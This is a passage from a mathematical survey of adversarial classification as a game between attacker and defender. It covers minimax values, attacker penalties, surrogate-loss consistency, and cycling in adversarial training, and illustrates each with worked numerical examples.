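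Heredia and colleagues use a construction of triangle-free graphs from a 1993 paper by Chung, Cleve and Dagum. It starts from a ring of five points, and each step makes six copies of the current graph and joins them without creating triangles. The number of points grows by a factor of 6, but the largest conflict-free set grows by a factor of at most 4. The share of points that a deterministic classifier can protect therefore shrinks by at least a third per step. This share is 2/5 for the ring and at most 0.053 after five steps, when the graph has 38,880 points. With equal weights, the gap is at least 0.447.

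Any graph can serve as the conflict graph of some data set. Give point $i$ the value 0 in coordinate $i$. In each other coordinate $j$, its value is $1.8\varepsilon$ if the graph joins $i$ to $j$, and $2.2\varepsilon$ if it doesn't. Under the maximum norm, joined points are at most $1.8\varepsilon$ apart, so the adversary can move both to the same place. All other pairs are $2.2\varepsilon$ apart, which is too far. If the graph has $n$ points and no triangles, the number of classes needed grows no faster than $\sqrt{n/\log n}$. The construction uses as many dimensions as points, so it proves that large gaps exist but doesn't show that they are common in real data. Heredia and colleagues leave open whether antiholes can also produce gaps near 1/2.

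### Many classes and continuous data

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim extended the transport approach to continuous data with any finite number of classes. The defender can use any soft classifier that is a Borel function of the input. García Trillos and García Trillos restate the result from both the attacker's side and the defender's.

Let $\mu_i$ be the mass of class $i$, so that the masses of all the classes add up to 1, and let $\tilde\mu_i$ be the same mass after an attack within the budget. The best reply to the attack gives the most common label at each place. Its accuracy is the total mass of the smallest measure $\lambda$ that is at least as large as every $\tilde\mu_i$ everywhere. The attacker-first value is therefore

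$$1-\min_{\tilde\mu_i,\,\lambda}\big\{\lambda(\mathcal X):\ \tilde\mu_i\le\lambda\ \text{for every class }i\big\},$$

where $\lambda(\mathcal X)$ is the total mass of $\lambda$. In the triangle, the optimal $\lambda$ has mass 1/6 at each of the three midpoints, and the value is 1 − 1/2.

The same minimum can be described using transport plans. With two classes, a plan paired grains from two heaps. A multimarginal plan can also group one grain from each of three or more heaps, provided the attacker can bring the whole group to one place, and it can leave grains on their own. The attacker looks for the plan with the smallest total mass of groups, where each group counts once however many grains it contains. Penka (2024) explains in *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* that this is a linear program for a finite sample, and numerical methods start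 from it.

On the defender's side, a function $g_i(x)$ replaces the numbers $q_i$. The defender maximizes

$$\sum_i\int g_i\,d\mu_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in A}g_i(x_i)\le1$$

for every set $A$ of classes and all points $x_i$ of those classes that the attacker can bring together. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim proved that this maximum equals the attacker's minimum, and that 1 minus either of them is the lowest adversarial risk of any soft classifier. The two values of the game are therefore equal for soft classifiers, on continuous as well as finite data.

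Kim and Kwon report that an optimal soft classifier and an optimal attack both exist under mild conditions on the attacker's possible moves. A fixed budget meets these conditions in Euclidean space.

An optimal $g$ also suggests an optimal classifier, which at each place gives label $i$ a probability equal to the largest value of $g_i$ among the class $i$ points within $\varepsilon$, or 0 if there are none, and assigns any remaining probability freely. For finite data, this is the classifier from the packing argument. For continuous data with a hard budget, García Trillos and García Trillos warn that the formula may not produce a Borel function, so the formula alone doesn't prove that an optimal classifier exists.

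## What changes when the attacker pays for its moves?

For two-class problems, Pinot and colleagues prove that no pure equilibrium exists, while Pydi and Jog prove that one always exists in Euclidean space. The two theorems concern different games. The attacker has a fixed budget in both, but in the game of Pinot and colleagues it also incurs a penalty for moving inputs. This penalty can make the sup-inf and inf-sup values differ even when the defender may use any classifier.

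### Two different payoffs

The attacker in the game with a price maximizes

$$R(f,Q)-\lambda\,\Omega(Q),$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 and $\Omega$ is one of two penalties. The mass penalty is the share of the data that the attacker moves. The norm penalty is the average distance by which it moves the data. The defender minimizes the same quantity, but since the penalty doesn't depend on the classifier, the best reply to a given attack is the same as before.

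Pinot and colleagues add the penalty to discourage needless moves, like those in the bell-curve equilibrium that they call pathological. For a self-driving car, an attacker who moves everything would alter every image that the camera might take on any trip, which they consider highly unrealistic. The penalty stands for limited computing power or the wish to avoid detection. Pydi and Jog reply that their theorem is about the standard adversarial risk, which has no penalty. (They describe the penalty as a replacement for the budget, but Pinot and colleagues keep both.)

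So the theorems are about different games, but the games are nearly the same when $\lambda$ is small. The mass penalty lowers the payoff, and therefore each value, by at most $\lambda$. Since the two values are equal without the penalty, they differ by at most $\lambda$ with it. Pydi and Jog's equilibrium is also still an approximate equilibrium, because the attacker can gain at most $\lambda$ by switching strategies and the defender can't gain anything.

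### Why no pair of moves is stable

Pinot and colleagues assume that each class has positive probability in every region of the input space, however small. The classifier is the sign of a continuous score, and a score of 0 counts as an error for either label. Both $\lambda$ and the budget are below 1, so the attacker always gains more from flipping an input's classification than it loses to the penalty for moving it.

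Against any classifier with the labels + and −, the attacker does best by moving only the correctly classified inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. Misclassified inputs already count as errors, and it can't flip inputs farther away. Under the mass penalty, the attacker can move the inputs anywhere on the other side within the budget, while under the norm penalty it moves each one to the nearest point of the boundary.

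This leaves no + inputs in the strip on the + side of the boundary. The strip still contains − inputs, which the classifier already got wrong, so the defender gains by relabeling the strip as −. That moves the boundary, and the attacker's old move is no longer its best reply. Therefore, no classifier is a best reply to the best attack against it.

For the two bell curves with a budget of 0.5 and a mass penalty of $\lambda=0.2$, the attacker's best reply to a threshold at 0 is to move only the 15% of the data that it can flip. Its payoff is 0.309 − 0.030 = 0.279. Shifting both classes by the full budget, which was the equilibrium attack without a penalty, would give only 0.309 − 0.2 = 0.109. But the smaller attack lets the defender reduce the error rate to 0.067 by relabeling, as in the first section.

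The proof relies on an unstated assumption that the classifier has a boundary. Suppose 60% of the data at every location has the label +. Then a classifier that always predicts + and an attacker who moves no data form a pure equilibrium, because no attack can raise the error rate above 0.4 and no other classifier can lower it while the data stays put. The theorem therefore needs the added condition that each class is strictly more common than the other at some location.

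### Why mixtures help again with two classes

Without a penalty, a soft classifier for two classes has the same risk as the average of its threshold classifiers, because one destination is the best for every threshold. A price removes this property. The attacker wants to pay for a move only at those thresholds where the move turns a right answer into a wrong one, but against a soft classifier it must decide once for all thresholds. Let $h(x)$ be the probability of the answer +, and let $c(x,x')$ be what the penalty charges for a move, before multiplying by $\lambda$. For a − input at $x$,

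$$\sup_{x'}\big[h(x')-\lambda c(x,x')\big]\;\le\;\int_0^1\sup_{x'}\big[\mathbf 1[h(x')>t]-\lambda c(x,x')\big]\,dt,$$

where both suprema run over the moves within the budget. The left side can be strictly smaller, and then the soft classifier may do better than all of its threshold classifiers.

For example, suppose half the data is at 0 with label − and half is at 1 with label +. The attacker has a budget of 1 and is subject to the mass penalty with $\lambda=0.2$. A classifier's penalized risk is the attacker's best payoff against it.

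- Defender first: a classifier that is right at both points has a penalized risk of 0.8, because the attacker can flip every input at a price of 0.2. A classifier that is wrong at one of the points has a penalized risk of at least 0.5, and always answering − achieves this.
- Attacker first: moving all the − inputs to 1 makes the error rate 0.5 for every classifier and costs 0.1, for a payoff of 0.4.
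- Soft classifier: answer + with probability 0.4 to the left of 1/2 and with probability 0.6 from 1/2 onwards. Each input is wrong with probability 0.4 where it is. Crossing the middle raises this by 0.2, which only covers the price, so the penalized risk is 0.4.

The soft classifier shows that no attack can guarantee more than 0.4, so the gap for deterministic classifiers is 0.1. For other prices, it is half of $\lambda$ or half of $1-\lambda$, whichever is smaller. The threshold classifiers are much worse than the soft classifier that they come from:

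| Threshold | Threshold classifier | Penalized risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Always + | 0.5 |
| From 0.4 to just below 0.6 | Right at both points | 0.8 |
| 0.6 or more | Always − | 0.5 |

Their average is 0.56, compared with 0.4 for the soft classifier.

Mixing also helps with the bell curves. Under the mass penalty, an input costs a deterministic classifier 1 if it is wrong without an attack, $1-\lambda$ if the attacker can flip it, and 0 otherwise. The penalized risk is therefore

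$$\lambda R_0(f)+(1-\lambda)R_\varepsilon(f),$$

where $R_0$ is the error rate without an attacker. A threshold at 0 minimizes both terms, so no deterministic classifier has a penalized risk below 0.279.

Suppose the defender now draws the threshold from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 with equal probabilities. A move of at most 0.5 crosses at most one of these thresholds, so it raises the probability of an error by at most 0.2, which equals the penalty for the move. The attacker therefore gains nothing by moving any input, and the penalized risk is the mixture's ordinary error rate, 0.211.

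Pinot and colleagues prove that such an improvement is always possible. Mixing any classifier that has a boundary with the defender's best reply to the attack against it strictly lowers the penalized risk under the mass penalty, provided the original classifier's weight is below 1 but above both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. They prove a similar result for the norm penalty.

For mixtures, the two values are still equal under either penalty. Each penalty is an average over the transport plan, so the payoff stays linear in the plan, and neither penalty jumps up in the limit of a sequence of plans. The proof by Meunier and colleagues therefore still works if the attacker may split mass.

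### Is the cause a gap or a missing optimum?

Pinot and colleagues conclude from their theorem that the attacker-first value is always strictly smaller than the defender-first value. They take this to mean that a transferable attack, which must work against every classifier, is never as good as one tailored to a known classifier. But the absence of an equilibrium doesn't prove that the values differ, since they may be equal while one of the players has no optimal strategy.

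Their theorem on mixtures supplies part of what is missing. If a classifier with a boundary is optimal among deterministic ones, some mixture has lower risk. By weak duality, the attacker-first value is no higher than the mixture's risk, so it is strictly below the deterministic classifier's risk. For the bell curves, this gap is at least 0.067.

Under the mass penalty, an optimal deterministic classifier always exists in Euclidean space if the defender may use any region. Both terms of the penalized risk satisfy the inequality for unions and intersections from the section on two-class problems, so the same construction gives an optimal region. If the optimal classifier is constant, the attacker can match its risk only by moving almost no mass, which is possible only when one class is at least as common as the other everywhere. Otherwise, a constant optimum means there is a gap between the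 sup-inf and inf-sup values.

The conclusion also holds when the defender is restricted to the continuous scores of Pinot and colleagues. The restriction can't lower the defender-first value, and it doesn't change the attacker-first value, because continuous scores can come as close as desired to the Bayes error on a fixed distribution. For the norm penalty, their result on mixtures also implies a gap whenever a classifier with a boundary is optimal.

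### Costs that allow a continuous optimal classifier

*On a Class of Adversarial Classification Problems which admit a Continuous Solution* (Carlier and Sylvestre, 2025) also includes a cost for the attacker's moves, but replaces the 0–1 loss with a convex function of the score. The defender chooses a continuous score $h$ on a compact input space. The attacker pays $c_i(x,z)$ to move an input of class $i$ from $x$ to $z$, and nothing to leave it at $x$. If each $c_i$ is lower semicontinuous, meaning that the cost never jumps up in the limit of a sequence of moves, the two values are equal and the attacker has an optimal attack.

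This result covers both penalties of Pinot and colleagues, including their fixed budget, which is equivalent to an infinite penalty for moves beyond $\varepsilon$. Penalizing the attacker for moving inputs can therefore make the sup-inf and inf-sup values differ for the 0–1 loss of deterministic classifiers, but not for a convex loss of the score. The hinge loss connects this result to mixtures because, for a score $h$ between −1 and 1, it is exactly twice the error probability of a soft classifier that answers + with probability $(1+h)/2$.

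The defender has a continuous optimal score under three further conditions:

- The costs are continuous.
- The loss on + inputs never rises as the score rises, and the loss on − inputs never falls.
- Each loss grows without limit as the score moves in the wrong direction.

The data may have any distribution. A fixed budget violates the first condition, and so does the mass penalty, which applies in full to even the smallest move.

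The proof looks at the attacker's best net payoff from an input of class $i$ at $x$,

$$\varphi_i(x)=\max_z\big[\ell_i(h(z))-c_i(x,z)\big].$$

A small change in $x$ changes the cost only a little, so it also changes $\varphi_i$ only a little, however irregular the score is. In a sequence of scores whose risks approach the defender-first value, the scores may not converge, but their functions $\varphi_i$ are bounded, and the same bound on how fast they can vary applies to all of them. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, a subsequence of these functions therefore converges uniformly.

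The limits $\varphi_i$ cap the loss that the defender may allow at each place $z$:

$$\ell_i(h(z))\;\le\;\min_x\big[\varphi_i(x)+c_i(x,z)\big].$$

The cap for + inputs gives a lower bound on the score at $z$, and the cap for − inputs gives an upper bound. Both bounds are continuous in $z$, and the lower bound never exceeds the upper bound. Every continuous score between them is optimal.

In the two-point example, suppose the attacker has no fixed budget but incurs a penalty of 0.2 per unit of distance. The defender can answer + with probability $0.4+0.2x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and keep the probability constant outside this interval. Moving an input by a distance $d$ then raises its error probability by at most $0.2d$, which is the penalty for the move. The penalized risk is 0.4 again, but the soft classifier no longer jumps in the middle.

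Carlier and Sylvestre computed solutions on a circle of circumference 1, using 1,000 grid points and the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yh})$. They replaced the attacker's maximum with a smooth average controlled by a parameter, similar to the entropic game in the section on mixtures. When each class occupied one half of the circle and the cost equaled distance, reducing this parameter made the optimal classifier more confident and less smooth. The attack visibly split mass only at the smallest value they tried, 0.001.

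The second experiment varied the cost by raising the distance to different powers. Distances on this circle are below 1, so a higher power lowers the cost of a move. As the power increased, the attacked classes moved closer together and the classifier became less confident. In a third experiment, moves of up to 0.1 had no cost and the classes occupied alternating intervals. With ten intervals, the attacker could make the two classes coincide at no cost, so the classifier could not tell them apart.

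### A limit on the average distance

An ordinary Wasserstein ball limits only the average distance moved. This works much like a penalty on distance, because the attacker moves points where each unit of distance causes the most errors. Pydi and Jog leave open whether their results extend to more general attackers. The two-point example shows that, for deterministic classifiers, the sup-inf and inf-sup values can differ when only the average distance is limited.

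Suppose the distance the attacker moves inputs, averaged over all the data, can be at most 0.1. The best deterministic classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two points. The attacker must then move an input 0.5 to flip it, so it can flip at most a fifth of the data, which gives an error rate of 0.2. Any other boundary between the points is closer to one of them, so the attacker can flip that class with shorter moves and cause more errors. A classifier that is wrong at one of the points has an error rate of at least 0.5 before the attacker moves anything. The defender-first value is therefore 0.2.

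An attacker who goes first can move 10% of the data from 0 to 1, which guarantees an error rate of 0.1. It can't guarantee more, because the defender could draw a threshold uniformly between 0 and 1. A move of length $d$ then succeeds with probability at most $d$, so the error rate is at most the average distance moved. The random threshold removes the gap of 0.1, in line with the theorem of Meunier and colleagues on mixtures.

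### Two restricted games with known equilibria

Some games restrict the players enough that we can write down an equilibrium. In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who can't query the target classifier and knows only its family, such as a network architecture. The attacker trains a generator, a network that turns an input, its label and random noise into an attacked input within the budget. The generator plays against a representative classifier from the same family.

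Bose and colleagues use Fan's theorem to show that the two values are equal if the loss is convex, the family of classifiers is convex and the generator can produce every attack within the budget. The family may contain all measurable functions, or all linear functions of a fixed set of features. Networks of one architecture don't form a convex family, so the theorem doesn't cover them. (The game also has a version with a term weighted by $\lambda$, but there the term is the classifier's loss on clean data, not a price for the attacker.)

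For logistic regression with scores $w\cdot x$ and a budget $\varepsilon$ on the change in each coordinate, they give the equilibrium explicitly. The defender minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)\big],$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If the minimizer $w^*$ has no zero entries, the attacker's equilibrium move is

$$x\;\mapsto\;x-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w^*).$$

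This attack shifts all inputs of a class by the same amount, like the equilibrium attack on the bell curves when moves carry no penalty. It is the attacker's best move against $w^*$ for every input. The loss on the shifted data is convex in $w$, and its slope at $w^*$ is zero, the same as that of the defender's original objective, so $w^*$ is the defender's best reply to the attack.

The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, but Bose and colleagues also ran experiments on them. They trained attacks on CIFAR-10 against a ResNet-18 and tested them on other architectures. Their attack raised the error rate of VGG-16 networks from 11.2% to 93.8%, while the best of four other methods raised it to 77.4%. Against an adversarially trained network, the error rate rose only from 12.9% to 21.6%.

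Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, fix the classifier and let the defender shift its inputs instead. The attacker and the defender simultaneously each add a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$ to the input. The attacker knows the original input, but the defender chooses its shift, or a distribution over shifts, without seeing it. The attacker wins if the label changes under a linear approximation of the score around the original input.

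When the boundary is straight, the attacker's best move is a step of length $\varepsilon$ directly toward it, whatever the defender does. This is the fast gradient method, a standard attack. The defender's best reply is a shift that protects the largest possible share $s$ of the data, so the error rate at equilibrium is $1-s$.

Suppose the boundary is at 0 and both players may shift inputs by up to 1. Of the inputs, 60% are labeled + and lie at 0.5, and 40% are labeled − and lie at −3. Without a defense, the attacker can push all the + inputs across the boundary. If the defender shifts everything to the right by 0.8, the + inputs stay at or above 0.3 and the − inputs stay below −1, so there are no errors.

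Pal and Vidal describe the defense as randomized smoothing, because the defender draws uniformly from all the optimal shifts. They point out that the best distribution depends on the classifier, unlike the Gaussian noise that randomized smoothing usually adds. But any single optimal shift does equally well, so this game also has a pure equilibrium.

The result requires that no data lie within $2\varepsilon$ of a bend in the boundary. If the boundary bends often, much of the data may lie that close to one. Pal and Vidal consider the requirement reasonable for networks with piecewise linear scores because the bends have zero volume, but the requirement covers the whole region within $2\varepsilon$ of them, which has positive volume.

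## Do the values coincide for the losses used in training?

Minimizing a classifier's error rate directly is impractical. A small change to a network's weights usually leaves every predicted label the same, so the 0–1 loss has zero gradient almost everywhere and gradient descent can't reduce it. Minimizing the error rate on a data set is also NP-hard in general. Training therefore minimizes a surrogate loss that is easier to optimize. When there are two classes and the defender can choose any function, the two values of the game are equal for a wide range of surrogate losses, including some that aren't convex. However, a function with a nearly optimal surrogate loss under attack can still have a high error rate under attack.

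### The two values with a surrogate loss

Let the labels be +1 and −1. The network gives each input a score $f(x)$, and the classifier answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. The surrogate loss is $\phi(y f(x))$, where $\phi$ is a function that never increases, so the loss is small when the score has the right sign and is large. The defender-first value becomes

$$\inf_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(y f(x')\big)\Big].$$

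If the attacker goes first, the defender can choose the best score at each place separately. Where the label +1 has probability $\eta$, the lowest possible expected loss is

$$C_\phi(\eta)=\inf_{\alpha}\big[\eta\,\phi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)\big],$$

and the attacker-first value is

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[C_\phi(\eta_Q(x))\big],$$

where $\eta_Q(x)$ is the probability of +1 at $x$ after the attack. For the 0–1 loss, $C_\phi(\eta)$ is the smaller of $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, and its average is the Bayes error.

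Frank and Niles-Weed proved in 2022 that the sup-inf and inf-sup values are equal for any data in Euclidean space if the defender may use any Borel function. The loss must be lower semicontinuous, and it must never increase and must tend to 0 as the score grows. An optimal attack always exists, and so does an optimal function if scores may be infinite. Unlike the earlier minimax theorem, this one doesn't require the loss to be convex.

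The two bell curves with a budget of 0.5 show how this works for four losses:

| Loss | $\phi(\alpha)$ | Optimal score at $x$ | Both values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-\alpha)$ | 1 if $x>0$, otherwise −1 | 0.617 |
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-\alpha})$ | $x$ | 0.582 |
| Exponential | $e^{-\alpha}$ | $x/2$ | 0.882 |
| Margin | $\min(1,\max(0,1-\alpha))$ | 1 if $x>0$, otherwise −1 | 0.309 |

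The margin loss is not convex, because it stops rising once the score has the wrong sign. In all four games, the optimal attack is to shift each class by the full budget, as it was for the 0–1 loss. The label +1 then has probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$ at $x$. For the exponential loss, the defender's best reply is the score $x/2$, which gives an average loss of $e^{-1/8}\approx0.882$. If the defender commits to $x/2$ first, the attacker can do no better than the full shift, because the score increases with $x$.

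### Why the loss need not be convex

The proof replaces the score at each point with a pair $(a,b)$, where $a$ is the loss there for label +1 and $b$ is the loss for label −1. A score $\alpha$ gives the pair $(\phi(\alpha),\phi(-\alpha))$. The adversarial risk is convex in these pairs, since the supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema. But the pairs that come from scores form a curve, which isn't a convex set.

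Frank and Niles-Weed therefore first let the defender choose any nonnegative pair with

$$\eta\,a+(1-\eta)\,b\ \ge\ C_\phi(\eta)\qquad\text{for every }\eta\text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

This larger set is convex. For the margin loss, it includes the pair (1/2, 1/2), which no single score can give but a coin flip between the scores 1 and −1 would. The Fenchel–Rockafellar theorem, which equates a convex minimum with a concave maximum, implies that the defender's minimum over this set equals the attacker-first value. The theorem applies directly only if the data lie in a bounded region. Otherwise, Frank and Niles-Weed cut off everything beyond a large radius and let the radius grow.

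It remains to show that the extra pairs don't help the defender. This is easy for the exponential loss, where $C_\phi(\eta)=2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}$ and the condition on the pairs simplifies to $ab\ge1$. Scores give exactly the pairs with $ab=1$, so the defender can lower any other allowed pair until it corresponds to a score. Because $C_\phi$ is strictly concave, only one pair is optimal for each label probability. Frank and Niles-Weed use this to show that nearly optimal choices converge along a subsequence and that an optimal function exists.

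This function determines a label probability $\hat\eta(x)$ at every point the attacker can reach, including points where the attacked data have no mass. An optimal attack moves each +1 point to where $\hat\eta$ is lowest within the budget and each −1 point to where it is highest.

The same attack works for every other loss in the theorem. The smallest score $\alpha$ that minimizes $\eta\phi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\phi(-\alpha)$ never falls as $\eta$ rises. When the defender uses this score with $\eta=\hat\eta(x)$, +1 points therefore still incur the largest loss where $\hat\eta$ is lowest, and −1 points where it is highest. This makes the attack and the score function best replies to each other, whether or not the loss is convex. For the bell curves, $\hat\eta(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, and each score in the table is a function of $\hat\eta(x)$.

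### One attack against every optimal function

Take any optimal function $f^*$ and any optimal attack $Q^*$. The average loss of $f^*$ on $Q^*$ is at least the attacker-first value and at most the defender-first value. Since these are equal, two conditions must hold, which Frank and Niles-Weed call complementary slackness:

- $Q^*$ does as much harm to $f^*$ as moving every point to its worst place would.
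- At almost every place in the attacked data, $f^*$ has the best possible score for the label probabilities there.

Conversely, any function and attack that meet both conditions are optimal. Each optimal attack is a strongest attack against every optimal function, however much these functions differ elsewhere.

Frank and Niles-Weed's explanation of transfer attacks, mentioned in the first section, relies on this result. In their view, the weakness lies in the data distribution rather than in a particular network. They expect the argument to extend to networks that are close to optimal, and it does for the surrogate loss. If a network's adversarial surrogate risk exceeds the value of the game by $\delta$, its surrogate loss under $Q^*$ is still at least the value, so no other attack can raise that loss by more than $\delta$.

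This leaves much of the observed transfer unexplained. Ordinary training does not account for the attacker, so the networks it produces can be far from optimal in this game. Yet Bose and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between such networks and much less well to an adversarially trained one. The theorem guarantees only that $Q^*$ causes a loss equal to the value of the game, which may be small.

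In practice, an attacker also computes its moves against one particular network, and these moves may not be an optimal attack. For the bell curves and the hinge loss, moving only the points that can cross 0 is a best reply to the optimal score, but the first section showed that it is a poor attack when the attacker moves first. For the exponential loss, the full shift is the only best reply to $x/2$, because every step toward the other class raises the loss. Frank and Niles-Weed say that computing optimal attacks in general is an open problem.

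### Low surrogate loss, high error rate

Training produces a sequence of functions whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum. A loss is consistent if, for every data distribution, the error rate of such a sequence also approaches its minimum. Without an attacker, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at 0, so the hinge, logistic and exponential losses all qualify. A loss is adversarially consistent if the same is true of the surrogate risk and the error rate under attack, but no convex loss has this property.

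In one counterexample, all the data are at 0, each label has probability 1/2, and the budget is 1. The classifier's score is $s$ to the right of 0 and $-s$ elsewhere, for some small positive $s$. The attacker moves every +1 point to the left and every −1 point to the right, so the error rate is 1. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error rate of 1/2.

| $s$ | Exponential loss under attack | Error rate under attack |
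|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.718 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.010 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

No function can have an exponential loss below 1 here, so the losses approach the minimum while the error rate stays at 1. This happens because scores very close to 0 have almost the same exponential loss whether they are positive or negative. Both values of the surrogate game are 1, and the function that is 0 everywhere is optimal for both losses. Frank and Niles-Weed use a similar example in their 2023 paper, with the data spread over a ball.

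They prove that such scores are the only obstacle. A loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

$$\inf_{\alpha}\ \tfrac12\big[\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big]\;<\;\phi(0),$$

which means that even where the labels are equally common, the defender does better with some nonzero score than with 0. For a convex loss, the average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$ is never below $\phi(0)$. For the margin loss, the scores 1 and −1 have an average loss of 1/2, while $\phi(0)=1$. In the example, the margin loss of the bad function is 1 for every $s$, so training would move away from it to a constant score of 1 or −1, with a loss of 1/2.

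The proof uses an approximate form of complementary slackness. A nearly optimal function must have nearly optimal scores on the attacked data, and the condition keeps these scores away from 0 except on a vanishing share of the data. An attack that changes the sign of such a score must also change the loss noticeably, so the function can't have both a low surrogate loss and a high error rate.

### When a convex loss works

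A convex loss may still be adversarially consistent for a particular data distribution. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, shows that if the data have a density and the loss is consistent without an attacker, then it is adversarially consistent for these data exactly when all the optimal classifiers for the 0–1 loss are equivalent. Two optimal classifiers are equivalent if every classifier whose +1 region contains the intersection of their +1 regions and lies inside the union is also optimal.

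For the bell curves, this is the case when the budget is below 1, half the distance between the means. With a budget of 1.5, "always +1" and "always −1" are both optimal, with a risk of 1/2. The threshold at 0 lies between them but has a risk of 0.691, so the two optimal classifiers aren't equivalent. If the defender uses the scores $s$ and $-s$ on the two sides of this threshold, the exponential loss is 1.043 for $s=0.1$ and 1.004 for $s=0.01$. As $s$ shrinks to 0, the loss approaches its minimum of 1, but the risk stays at 0.691.

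Two Gaussians with the same mean but different variances cause no such problem at any budget. Frank also reports a distribution for which the optimal classifier is unique without an attacker but not unique at any positive budget. There is still no general test for which distributions avoid the problem.

The attacker faces no similar difficulty. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, shows that an optimal attack for the surrogate loss is also optimal for the 0–1 loss. (This requires a loss that is consistent without an attacker. The loss $\max(0,-\alpha)$, for example, is 0 for a score of 0 under every attack, so every attack is optimal for it.)

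### How much error a given surrogate loss allows

Frank also bounds how far a function's adversarial risk can be from optimal. Let $R_*$ and $R_{\phi,*}$ be the values of the games with the 0–1 loss and the surrogate loss, and let $R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(f)$ be the adversarial surrogate risk of $f$. Suppose that, after some optimal attack, the probability of +1 differs from 1/2 by at least $a$ almost everywhere in the data. Then

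$$R_\varepsilon(f)-R_*\;\le\;\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(f)-R_{\phi,*}}{\phi(0)-C_\phi(\tfrac12-a)},$$

provided the denominator is positive. An adversarially consistent loss meets this condition even with $a=0$, so the bound then holds for all data. For the margin loss, it allows an excess error of 5.24 times the excess loss.

This factor is larger than necessary, since Frank and Niles-Weed had already proved a factor of 1 for the margin loss. In their proof, the two games have the same value because $C_\phi(\eta)$ is the smaller of $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ for both losses. The margin loss is never below the 0–1 loss, so subtracting the common value from both risks gives the bound.

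For convex losses, the bound requires a positive $a$. In one of Frank's examples, the data lie in two intervals on either side of 0, and each point's label matches its side with probability 3/4. If the budget is too small to move any point across 0, the original data are already an optimal attack, and $a=1/4$. The excess error is then at most 5.24 times the excess hinge loss and at most 19.5 times the excess exponential loss.

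If the attacker can't force any errors, so that $R_*=0$, the adversarial risk is at most the adversarial surrogate risk divided by $\phi(0)$. This is because every point that the attacker can flip has a worst-case loss of at least $\phi(0)$.

The bell curves fit neither case, because the attacked classes are equally common at 0 and nearly so around it. For such data, Frank proves a weaker bound that depends on how much of the attacked data lies where the labels are almost equally common. For example, the share of data where the probability of +1 is between 0.4 and 0.6 rises from 10% with no attacker to 28% at a budget of 0.5 and 96% at 0.9. At a budget of 1, the labels are equally common everywhere, and the bound no longer applies.

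### Comparing two classifiers

Consistency concerns only functions whose surrogate risk approaches the minimum, so a consistent surrogate may still rank two given classifiers incorrectly. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) show in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that a loss ranks all classifiers by their error under attack only if it is a positive multiple of the 0–1 loss plus a constant for each label. Their result covers attackers limited by a Wasserstein distance of any order, including the fixed-budget case.

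The ranking can be almost completely wrong. Suppose ten equally likely points all have the label +1 and are so far apart that the attacker can't move one near another.

| Classifier | Scores within reach of the points | Exponential loss | Margin loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely right | 0.01 at all ten | 0.990 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Mostly wrong | 3 at one, −0.01 at nine | 0.914 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

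Both losses are lower for the classifier that is wrong on nine of the ten points, because its high confidence on the tenth outweighs nine narrow errors. Le and colleagues prove that for any positive budget, some data set produces such a reversal between a classifier with an error rate of 0 and one with an error rate arbitrarily close to 1. Their result covers the hinge, logistic and exponential losses and cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks. It also covers the margin loss, although that loss is adversarially consistent. On CIFAR-10, they found pairs of trained networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy under attack had the higher error rate under attack.

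### Alternating training can cycle

Equal values also don't guarantee that training finds an equilibrium. Adversarial training alternates between attacking the current classifier and training it on the attacked data. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, analyze this procedure for linear scores and the hinge loss, with a small penalty on large weights. They call a feature non-robust if its mean for each label is no farther from 0 than the budget, so the attacker can cancel or reverse its link with the label.

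This example has a single such feature, which equals 0.5 for label +1 and −0.5 for label −1. The score is $wx$, the budget is 1, and the penalty is $0.05\,w^2$. The product of the feature and the label is the same for both classes, so the table lists only that product.

| Round | Feature times label in training | Trained weight $w$ | Hinge loss after the next attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
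| 1 | −0.5 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −2 | 4 |

From then on, the weight alternates between 2/3 and −2. Each attack makes the feature favor the wrong label under the current weight, so training changes the weight's sign, and the attacker then reverses the attack.

The loss is convex in $w$, so the earlier minimax theorem applies, and both values of this game are 1. At the equilibrium, the attacker moves every point to 0 and the defender chooses $w=0$. Balcan and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists for any number of features, if the features are independent given the label and their means for the two labels are opposite. All equilibria have the same classifier, which gives no weight to non-robust features.

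In every round, alternating training instead reverses the sign of each non-robust weight or sets it to zero. Balcan and colleagues prove that, for a class of data with one robust feature and many non-robust ones, the weights never converge if the weight penalty is large enough. The weights also fail to converge in their experiments.

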